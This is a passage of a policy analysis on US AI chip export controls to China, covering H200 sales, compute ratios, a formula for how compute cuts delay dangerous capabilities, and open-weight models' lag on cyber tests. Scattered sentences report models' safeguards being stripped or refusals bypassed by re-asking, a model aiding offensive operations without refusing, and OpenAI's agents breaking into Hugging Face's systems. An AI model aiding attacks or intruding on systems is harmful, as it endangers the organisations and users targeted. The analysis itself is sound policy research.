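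"Almost entirely" goes too far, because BIS can count the chips it licenses, and an American laboratory can check what they are before they leave. The conditions that fail cover what happens inside China and Nvidia's supply chain. The cap also depends on the administration, since officials can change the rule or approve sales above the limit.

### Beijing turned most of the chips away

China's government kept the H200 from having nearly the effect that Egan and Sanders feared, and its earlier treatment of the H20 had foreshadowed this. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion of inventory when the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, as Dyos (2025) reports in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*. Trump called the chip "obsolete" after deciding to allow its sale again, which was fair for training but not for inference. China's internet regulator then banned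 companies from buying it in September 2025, according to Saari (2025) in *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia's Geopolitical Strategy*.

Phillips-Robins and Tan cite reports that Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s. But Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the chip was not permitted, and the government told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Egan and Sanders had noticed this by mid-January and thought the vagueness might be deliberate, because it sustained demand for Huawei's chips and left Beijing free to change its policy. According to *Ball game's over*, by mid-May Washington had cleared sales to ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had not delivered any H200s.

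Deliveries then began on the small scale that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS described to Congress in July. He said that buyers had to accept inspections but did not say whether any had taken place. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, names Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek among the companies that Beijing had reportedly allowed to buy. The foundation's analyst Jack Burnham argues that even small sales are dangerous because the Chinese army may use the chips directly. That could be true for a particular military laboratory, but small sales matter very little for the national lead, since 5,000 H200s would add 0.25% to a stock of 2 million.

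Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that even those shipments had stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's figure of nearly 900,000 licensed chips is very close to the CNAS cap, though it may include weaker products. If most were H200s, Washington had been willing to license about as many as Egan and Sanders calculated, and Beijing was the main obstacle to sales.

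Chinese companies had other ways to use American chips in 2026, and these probably mattered more than licensed sales. An opinion article in the *Hindustan Times*, *Jensen Huang's Offense Wasn't Infidelity*, cites an unattributed estimate that the November limits on sales to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries could cut the expected growth of China's AI compute by a third. The estimate is hard to reconcile with *Ball game's over*, which says the scale of such evasion "seems marginal".

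Huang's resignation and return have moved the argument from licensed sales to Nvidia's own conduct. The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that the board has set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance and is looking for a chief compliance officer. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS argued on Bloomberg television that the allegations of chip diversion and Chinese influence were serious and needed a thorough investigation, according to CNAS. An investigation would help establish how chips reached China without a licence, but licensing is a separate decision, and the administration could still start approving sales again next year.

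### Would sales keep China dependent?

The leverage David Sacks expects from selling chips to China depends on how hard it would be for Chinese developers to leave Nvidia. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades building CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its GPUs. A laboratory that has written its code for CUDA and trained its staff on it would have to redo much of that work to switch to Huawei chips. On this view, each H200 sold in China takes a customer from Huawei and helps pay for Nvidia's next design.

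Egan partly accepts this argument. In *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, published in Just Security, she compares a chip to a generator. The manufacturer can't turn off a generator after selling it, and the owner can replace it or run it alongside another make. A utility company, by contrast, keeps a hold over its customers because it can raise prices or cut the supply. She prefers renting out computing power or selling access to American models as ways to get that kind of hold.

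Egan's best evidence that Chinese laboratories can move away from Nvidia comes from American companies. Anthropic originally trained its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs and has since moved most of its work to chips from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind also once relied on Nvidia and now trains its Gemini models on Google's own processors. Both made the change without a government telling them to. Egan expects Chinese laboratories, whose government is telling them to leave Nvidia, to manage it too.

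The comparison shows that software alone won't keep a determined customer from switching, but it proves less about hardware. Anthropic and Google had excellent alternatives, whereas a Chinese laboratory that leaves Nvidia has to accept slower chips that are in short supply. Chinese companies might therefore stay with Nvidia for years because they need the compute, regardless of CUDA. This supports Egan's case, because a customer who stays only until Huawei can supply enough chips is not dependent in the way Sacks's argument requires. Some are already preparing to switch. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei is trying to make CUDA programs run on other hardware.

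Beijing's refusals weaken Sacks's case more than anything Egan wrote. A plan to make China dependent on American chips can't work if the Chinese government controls chip imports and stops them when it sees dependence growing. *Ball game's over* makes a similar point from the opposite side of the argument. It describes Chinese officials who concluded that American suppliers were unreliable after Washington permitted the H20, banned it and permitted it again. They were prepared to let their companies have worse models for a while to build a strong chip industry. The commentary compares this with China's long exclusion of Visa and Mastercard, which gave a domestic card network time to catch up.

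### Do bans speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Another argument for selling is that a scarcity of American chips helps Huawei. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that Chinese companies that can't buy American chips have to buy Chinese ones, and the larger market attracts more investment. Huawei already sells phones and network equipment across Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, which would help it sell data centre chips there once they were good enough. The commentary recommends selling China chips that are highly capable but not the best. In May 2025, Jensen Huang called export controls "a failure".

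This has some historical support. Washington cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and by September 2023 the company was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China. But a Wall Street Journal article that CNAS (2025) excerpted argues that Xi Jinping was backing efforts to replace Nvidia long before the United States restricted its chips. Both can be true, because China already wanted to replace Nvidia and the restrictions gave its companies a reason to buy Chinese chips.

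In the short run, a lost Nvidia sale probably adds little to Chinese chip output. SemiAnalysis based its low forecast for 2026 on a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, and extra orders do not produce more of it if Huawei is already using all it can get. Over five or ten years, more revenue could pay for factories that remove the shortage. This objection is therefore weaker for someone who expects the important advances in AI to come soon than for someone who expects them in the 2030s.

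Egan claims that access to American chips "will not meaningfully diminish" China's efforts to make its own, but the evidence is against her. *Ball game's over* quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks large purchases of the H200 could slow the adoption of Chinese alternatives and weaken the incentive to write software for them. Beijing seems to agree, which would explain why it refused chips that its companies were desperate to buy. This still doesn't justify selling them. Since Beijing can turn imports on and off, it will probably admit American chips when they fill a gap and exclude them when they threaten Huawei. Burnham likewise describes the sales allowed in 2026 as a reversible measure to buy time.

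### Does the lead matter if superintelligence is far off?

In January 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in Foreign Affairs that much of chip policy depends on whether AI is heading for superintelligence (systems that far surpass people at every mental task) or a long plateau. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy quickly, they wanted controls tightened as far as officials could enforce them.

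Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) accepts the CNAS analysts' reasoning but argues that AI progress is probably leveling off. Delaying China would be very valuable if the United States could reach a decisive technology a few years earlier, but if no such technology is coming, a ban gives up sales in the world's largest chip market to protect a lead of little value. According to the commentary, scaling seemed to have stopped producing large gains, the leading models had become hard to tell apart, and the Chinese company Zhipu had built a model with similar coding abilities entirely on Chinese chips.

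Models released since that February have made large gains on tests that earlier ones mostly failed, so it is no longer safe to base policy on a plateau. These gains don't show that superintelligence is close, but those who want to relax the controls because progress has stopped must again prove that it has.

If AI progress plateaus, Egan's argument holds up better than Sullivan and Feldman's, because it does not assume that the race has an end point. Running models for millions of users and supplying them to other countries would take compute even if the models hardly improved. But the stakes would be lower, because an American lead would mean more customers and more influence over standards, which Washington could reasonably trade for revenue or a better relationship with Beijing. If each generation of AI instead helps to build the next, chips sold this year could affect who leads several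 years from now, and there would be much less reason to sell them.

### Capping China's total compute instead

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, and Noah Tan, both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accept that the administration wants to sell chips to China and ask how to limit the damage. They would allow exports only of chips about as good as those China already makes in commercial quantities, so Nvidia could compete with Huawei without giving China the benefits of faster American progress. They would also limit the number of chips sold so that total American compute stayed perhaps eight or nine times China's. John Moolenaar has proposed a stricter version that would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below ten to one.

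In the example above, with 20 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China, a ratio of nine to one would allow China about 220,000 more, and a ratio of eight to one would allow 500,000 more. The H200 cap allows 890,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan say the current rule might allow as many as 2 million H200s, more than twice the CNAS figure. They don't show how they got this number, but it is close to the 2.3 million that Egan and Sanders calculated for all the newly permitted chips, so it and the CNAS figure may cover different products.

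A ratio would allow China more compute over time, because the limit rises with American purchases. If American compute tripled to 60 million, a ratio of eight to one would let China have 7.5 million, almost four times what it started with. Egan and Sanders pointed out that a fixed quantity would instead let the American lead grow. Allowing exports only of chips no better than Huawei's would limit China's gains somewhat, since it would need more chips, data centres and electricity to reach the same total.

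To apply a ratio, officials also need to know how much compute China has. The administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Epoch AI puts the number of smuggled chips between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If China had 3 million in the example instead of 2 million, the ratio would already be below seven to one, and neither Moolenaar's rule nor the looser Carnegie version would permit any sales. Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge the difficulty and say that officials must decide which mistake they would rather make. Egan and Sanders have in effect already decided, since they call for "discipline, not further concessions" and argue that every advanced chip sent to China strengthens its AI industry.

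## Can chip controls slow the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities?

Egan and Sanders judge chip sales by how far they would let China catch up with the United States. Chip controls can also delay dangerous capabilities, but the effect is modest and wears off because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability.

### Two trends

Sanders himself described the problem in an interview with The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. He said developers need ever more compute to push the AI frontier forward, but less and less to reach a level that someone has already reached.

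The second trend is improving algorithmic efficiency, which means developers need less compute to reach a given capability. Efficiency improves as researchers find better training methods, model designs and ways to choose data. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Paul Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, reported that the compute used to train the largest models was doubling every seven months, while the compute needed for a fixed level of performance was halving every 8.4 months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 calculations to train in 2024 would take about 2 × 10^24 in 2028.

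The growing cost of training frontier models matters most for the American lead, because a country short of chips can't train the largest models, and those models keep getting larger. Sanders expects China to remain a "fast follower" as long as the United States dominates compute.

Many dangers arise once models reach a fixed level of capability, so the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level is especially important for safety. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is no less dangerous after American laboratories build a better one. Export controls may keep a developer below that level for a while, but the compute required keeps falling until the developer's existing chips are enough. Controls alone therefore delay the danger but do not prevent it, and a fast follower reaches that level soon after the leader.

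### Scharre's estimate of the delay

Scharre's report is the CNAS work that deals most directly with this delay. He imagined a developer who could never buy a chip better than those on sale in 2020, the year Nvidia released the A100. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. Matching the frontier would therefore cost this developer about twice as much as it cost others in 2022, nearly four times as much in 2024 and ten times as much by 2027. A training run that cost others $1.5 billion in 2026 would cost this developer more than $10 billion.

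He concluded that such a developer would quickly become unable to compete at the frontier but could still match any given model two to three years after it appeared. Compute restrictions were likely "to slow, but not halt" the spread of capabilities.

In his model, the cost penalty doubles every 25 months and algorithmic progress cancels one doubling in 8.4 months, so each year that the ban holds adds about four months to the delay. The delay reaches 28 months when the penalty is tenfold. This makes a lasting control much more effective, under the model, than a strict one that the government soon drops.

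Some of Scharre's dollar figures imply that costs fall faster than his assumptions allow. In his figures, the restricted developer's cost of matching a 2028 frontier model falls 200-fold in four years, from $120 billion to $600 million. If the cost halves every 8.4 months, as he assumes, it falls only 52-fold, to about $2.3 billion. The remaining factor of four is almost exactly what four years of better chips would add, so the calculation seems to include hardware improvements that the developer was assumed not to get. His estimate of two to three years doesn't depend on this mistake.

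The estimated delay depends on several assumptions that Scharre lists. He assumed perfect enforcement and no progress in Chinese chips, which makes the estimate too long. He also assumed that a developer could make up for old chips by buying more of them, which makes the estimate too short because it is difficult to get huge numbers of slow chips to work together. Finally, he assumed that better training methods would remain widely available, although some leading laboratories had already stopped publishing details of their models. If methods stay secret, dangerous capabilities will spread more slowly regardless of what happens to chips.

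Falling compute requirements also weaken rules inside the United States. Developers then had to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government, a threshold that reflected the limit of what anyone had built in 2023 rather than a known hazard. Scharre expected frontier runs to reach 10^28 by the late 2020s, and thought that about five years later a developer could get the same performance from 10^26. He suggested that the government might need to lower the threshold over time if models at that level proved able to help with biological weapons. He also wanted to combine chip rules with rules on models, such as export controls on certain trained models.

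### A formula for the delay

A short formula captures the reasoning. Suppose a capability takes C calculations when the first developer reaches it, and that this requirement halves every h months. After t months it takes C × 2^(−t/h). Now suppose that controls have cut another developer's compute by a factor of k, so that it can afford only C/k. It reaches the capability when 2^(−t/h) = 1/k, which gives:

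t = h × log2(k)

Each halving of a developer's compute therefore delays it by h months. Egan's 2025 report for CNAS uses an h of eight months. Her figure and Scharre's 8.4 months come from the same research by Anson Ho and colleagues, so they are not independent estimates. Scharre gives a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 13 months. If efficiency improved sixfold every year, a little faster than the 5.3-month figure implies, h would be about 4.6 months.

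| Cut in compute | k | Delay if h = 4.6 months | Delay if h = 8 months | Delay if h = 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.11 | 0.7 months | 1.2 months | 2.0 months |
| One third | 1.5 | 2.7 months | 4.7 months | 7.6 months |
| 40 per cent | 1.67 | 3.4 months | 5.9 months | 9.6 months |
| Tenfold | 10 | 15 months | 27 months | 43 months |

The smaller cuts correspond to estimates of smuggling. If smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, Grunewald and Fist's median estimate, stopping all smuggling would have delayed a given capability in China by about five weeks. At 40 per cent, the top of their range, the delay would have been about six months. At about a third, Epoch AI's later estimate, it would have been a little under five months. Withholding the 890,000 H200s from a country with 2 million H100-equivalents would cause a delay of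 about four months.

Because the formula is logarithmic, large cuts in compute produce moderate delays. Cutting a country's compute by 99 per cent instead of 90 per cent adds only 27 months to the delay. A very large gap between national chip stocks can therefore delay a particular dangerous capability by only a couple of years.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that the restricted developer's compute stays constant. If its compute instead doubles every g months, extra chips and better methods both help it catch up, and the delay falls to log2(k) ÷ (1/h + 1/g). For a developer whose compute doubles every year, a tenfold cut then causes a delay of 16 months, compared with 27 under the simple formula.

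The arrival of dangerous capabilities also depends less on a country's total compute than on how much one developer can put into one model. If ten laboratories each did one equally large training run a year and controls cut the country's compute tenfold, the government could give all the remaining compute to one laboratory, which would finish its model on time. The country would have one dangerous model when it might have had ten, but that model would arrive without delay.

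China appears to have far more computing power than it needs to do this. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train. A stock of 2 million H100-equivalents running at full speed could do that in about 48 minutes. The roughly 760 H200s that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence under the November 2026 rule could do it in about three months, or seven at 40 per cent of full speed. Chinese companies don't pool their chips in this way, and they need most of them for experiments and for serving customers, but a national chip shortage does little to prevent the training of one more model of this size.

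Chip controls can also limit inference, the running of a trained model. Some dangers depend on how many copies of a model someone can run, and a tenfold cut in compute reduces that number tenfold. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, the historian Chris Miller asks whether this changes the case for controls, which used to concern whether China could train a model and may now also concern whether it has the hardware to run one. Efficiency gains weaken this limit too. In the same conversation, Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, gives the example of a task that once took 500 GPU-hours and might now take 100. Controls can still limit a state that wants to run thousands of automated attacks at once, but they do little about a criminal who needs to run only one.

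Chinese developers can also copy American developers. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, using a fraction of the compute it would otherwise need. Egan's report says it is "widely believed" that DeepSeek's R1 benefited from OpenAI's know-how, through distillation or through conversations at Silicon Valley parties. Learning from an American model gives a developer some of the benefit of American chips without importing any, so k is smaller than the chip counts suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines this route because Chinese companies are so short of compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

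Finally, controls might change h. Critics often say that the controls force Chinese engineers to become more efficient, which would make the restrictions partly self-defeating. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects this on the grounds that leading American companies also constantly get more from a fixed budget. The dates support RAND to some extent. Ho and colleagues had measured the eight-month trend by March 2024, before DeepSeek's success, so the controls can't have created it, though they may have sped it up.

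Restricted laboratories may also discover fewer new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 improvements behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. Laboratories can also use methods that others have published, so h would stay short in China even if Chinese researchers found nothing new.

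### How the formula compares with actual models

Epoch AI's data allow a rough test. The organization scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and estimates the training compute of some models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 142.0 after about 3.3 × 10^25 calculations. DeepSeek's updated R1, released three months later, scored 142.2 with 4.0 × 10^24, about an eighth as many. With an h of eight months, the formula predicts a delay of 24 months.

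Kimi K2.5 is a similar case. It scored 148.2, slightly below GPT-5's 150.0, less than six months after GPT-5's release and with about an eleventh of the compute. The formula predicts a 28-month lag.

Both comparisons are imprecise. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, the scores are uncertain by several points, and the American models may have used more computing power than they needed to reach those scores. But measurement error does not easily explain why something predicted to take two years took three to six months. One likely reason is copying. Another is that recent progress has come largely from methods applied after the main training run, which Ho and colleagues' estimate was not designed to capture.

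To fit these two cases, h would have to be between one month and just over a month and a half. A tenfold cut would then cause a delay of three to five months, and stopping smuggling on the scale of CNAS's median would cause a delay of about a week. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a new value for h, but they suggest the table above is better read as an upper limit on how long a chip shortage delays a developer who can learn from the leaders.

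### The measured lag

Direct measurements also show Chinese and open-weight models trailing by months. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or eight points on its index. A separate Epoch AI comparison by country shows that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

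General scores are weak evidence of particular dangers, so tests of hacking ability are more relevant. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, published its first such comparison in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* puts two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the leading closed models. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

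AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five tries at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a long attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was longer than the headline figure.

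The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. It also warned that the result did not show whether these models would match the much larger jump two American models had made in April.

Other measurements suggest a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, when Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". It then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of a test based on 41 real flaws in Chrome's code.

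Public benchmarks may also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a four-month lag would be closer to eight months. According to the analysis, private tests can also overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open-weight models for these tests sometimes run them badly.

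SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap between the leading laboratory and other developers grows and shrinks in cycles, which an average can hide. A leading laboratory makes an advance, then other developers work out what it did and catch up. If so, the lag is longest just after a dangerous new ability appears, which is when delay is most useful.

These figures don't measure how much of the lag comes from the controls, because nobody can observe what the lag would have been without them. A critic in Lawfare argues that three years of tighter restrictions opened no durable gap and that the gap narrowed. But without the restrictions, Chinese developers might have drawn level, or they might have stayed a few months behind anyway by copying. The figures do limit what can be claimed for controls on their own. Even with ten times the compute and restrictions in force since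 2022, American developers reach a given level of hacking ability only about half a year before anyone with an internet connection can download a model that has it.

### Open weights

Chip controls restrict hardware exports, but they cannot stop people in any country from downloading a model once it is published. A criminal group can then use a model that took a Chinese laboratory years to build, without needing the chips to train it. AISI calls the resulting risk "persistent and irreversible", because nobody can recall the copies, monitor how people use them or ban a user.

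Safeguards that developers build into a model don't last long after its release. Scharre cites a case in which someone stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 with 19 hours of cheap training and posted the result online. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but testers got around the refusals by asking again. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive operations without refusing.

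The cost of running these models is no great obstacle either. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the American models they resembled. In October 2026 Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, since the fix shows where the flaw is, but it would let an attacker strike before users could install the fix. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer GPUs match the frontier within a year or less. Chip rules aimed at data centres hardly affect those GPUs.

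Open weights are nonetheless the best safety argument for restricting chips to China in particular. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 in hacking tests were Chinese, so anything that slows Chinese laboratories also delays the spread of their models to everyone else. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. A head start helps against hacking because flaws can be fixed. By the formula, ending all smuggling at CNAS's median rate would add at most about five weeks to this period. That is useful to a software company patching its products, but of little use against a pathogen, for which a vaccine may take far longer.

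American developers publish open-weight models too, which limits how much can be gained in this way. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. The best comparable Chinese model, which Alibaba had published 11 days earlier, scored 145.8. At Epoch AI's rate of eight points per four months, removing the Chinese model would have set the open-weight frontier back two or three months, to the level of the American model.

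People disagree about whether openly releasing AI models does more harm than good. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others. A critic in the same article answers that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both arguments are plausible for hacking. The defenders' case is much weaker for biological weapons, because a model can't patch people the way it can patch software.

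### The most dangerous models so far have been American

Restrictions on China can't delay a capability that appears first in the United States, as happened with hacking. AISI attributed some of the largest jumps in capability it had seen since it began testing in 2023 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, after Mythos Preview. Two months later, the best Chinese open-weight model kept pace with an earlier American model for about a third of the steps in AISI's 32-step attack, then stalled.

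The controls may even help American developers reach dangerous capabilities slightly sooner. Egan and Sanders want scarce manufacturing capacity to serve American buyers instead of Chinese ones. If American developers with 20 million H100-equivalents got the 890,000 that China might have bought, then by the formula they would reach each new level about two weeks sooner, and China would reach it about four months later. The American lead would grow, but dangerous capabilities would first appear two weeks earlier. For someone who wants to delay those capabilities, the controls would help only if it matters that a second country has to wait.

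Delaying a second developer from reaching a dangerous capability may well matter. More owners mean more chances of theft, misuse or accident, and an open-weight developer is a worse owner than one that can withdraw its model. Whether the delay does any good also depends on what American developers do in the meantime.

The US government briefly tried a more direct approach. According to Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 did not return until 30 June. Although Rasser supports strict chip export controls, he criticises the episode as a sign that the government has no standard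 way to assess a dangerous model and respond in proportion.

This was roughly the kind of rule that Scharre had proposed adding to chip controls two years earlier. It covered the models that had alarmed officials, which no restriction on Nvidia's sales to China could have done. In principle it could also hinder distillation, because a foreign developer needs access to a model's answers to copy them. It did not stop American companies from training more capable models, and it would not work on a model that anyone had already downloaded. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues on similar grounds for several layers of control, including limits on training compute and on access to finished models, because developers will find a way round any single one.

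## Where do the two reasons call for different rules?

People who want chip controls to protect the American lead and people who want them to delay dangerous AI can agree on stopping smugglers. They disagree about the chips that companies may lawfully use, because they want to limit different things. In early 2026, a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, complained in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that Washington had not decided what the controls should achieve or how to measure success. The goal affects who may rent chips, which countries may buy them, what American developers may do with theirs, and how many chips may be kept in one place.

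### Selling or renting

Egan and Lennart Heim's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (RAND, 2025) responds to the August 2025 agreement on H20 sales by proposing that American cloud companies buy the chips and sell Chinese customers computing time over the internet. American firms would earn money from both the chips and their use. The cloud company could check customers for links to China's armed forces and shut off access if a threat arose. Renewals would also provide more frequent chances to bargain than chip sales, because companies that buy chips replace them only every three or four years.

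For both safety and competition, renting out chips is better than selling them but worse than supplying none, because rented chips train models just as well. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Even if each were only as fast as the older H100, those chips could do 10^26 calculations in 77 days of nonstop use.

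Renewals may also give less leverage than Egan and Heim hoped. According to Tan, much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. That is longer than the usual gap between chip purchases. Washington could still demand an emergency shut-off, but it would depend on a foreign provider to comply.

Shutting off a rival's access to rented chips does more to protect a competitive lead than to improve safety. The rival can no longer use those chips to serve its customers or train its next model. But a finished model is a file that the rival can copy out before losing access. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer the 1,000 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model in a little over two hours. To prevent a dangerous model, the provider would have to recognise the danger before training ends.

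Most providers would find that difficult. They know who holds the account, who pays, and how many chips the customer uses and for how long. They can also ask for ownership records, which is enough to catch a Chinese company that rents thousands of chips in its own name. But a customer can hide behind a shell company, disguise its location with a virtual private network, or split a training job among several data centres so that no provider knows its full size.

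Customer checks reveal even less about what a customer is doing. Cloud companies could monitor the work their customers run, but they generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy. In her 2025 report for CNAS, Egan recommends confidential computing, which would make monitoring harder in some cases. The hardware keeps data encrypted even while the chip is processing it, so the cloud company can't read it. She wants to reassure friendly governments that worry about American surveillance. The cloud company would still know how large a job was, but it might not be able to tell a model trained on virus genomes from one trained on crop records.

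For the competition rationale, a cloud provider may only need to know whether a customer is Chinese. The safety rationale requires checks on any customer with a large job, including American customers, and some way to learn what the job will produce. A provider could do this without reading all of a customer's data, for example by requiring customers to submit large models for testing.

BIS's November 2026 rule focuses on who the tenant is. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Renting had appeared to be legal until then, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest chip importers as a result.

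Suppliers must now keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone from an embargoed country indirectly owns a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers training models that will go to companies from those countries. The 22 embargoed countries include Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the rule affects more than China. But the ownership checks would miss a criminal gang that rents chips through a Malaysian company with no owner from an embargoed country.

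The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and that it had backed a bill to change the law. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled chips and punish violations, as it already can for shipments. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate version has sponsors from both parties, but ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported on 17 November that the Senate had yet to pass it. The bill was not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach to the defence act. If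 it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The act would also cover rentals inside the United States, which the November rule doesn't clearly reach. Selling a chip to a company in Virginia is not an export, so BIS has little control over who rents it afterwards. Tan expects Chinese companies to consider American data centres if Washington restricts only foreign ones. Renting there would give them compute but also make them easier to watch, because American intelligence agencies can legally collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers. Knowing what Chinese developers are building would help with both safety and competition. It is unclear how much the agencies would learn, and Tan leaves open whether the intelligence would outweigh the security risks.

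### Other countries

The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 tried to limit compute almost everywhere. The closest allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other adversaries could buy none. Companies in the large middle group of countries could import limited quantities without a licence, and more if they met security standards and gave up Chinese technology. American companies could build data centres abroad as long as they kept most of their AI compute at home.

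The caps could serve either aim, because they stopped middle countries from overtaking the United States and limited the number of places where somebody could train a frontier model. The security standards also made models harder for anyone to steal. Making companies give up Chinese technology had more to do with competition with China.

Egan thought the goals were sound but the method was driving partners away. Poland's deputy prime minister called his country's exclusion from the top group "incomprehensible", Israel convened an emergency panel, and India signalled that it would object. Governments in Europe and the Gulf were already looking for ways to rely less on American suppliers.

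Her alternative keeps the largest clusters in the United States and its closest allies while supplying other partners with "subfrontier" compute under agreements negotiated country by country. She also wanted Congress to give the Development Finance Corporation, which invests American public money abroad, more funds and greater freedom to back AI projects. Senators from both parties have since taken up the idea of subsidies with a plan for a $500 million fund to help allied governments buy American technology, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* (2026).

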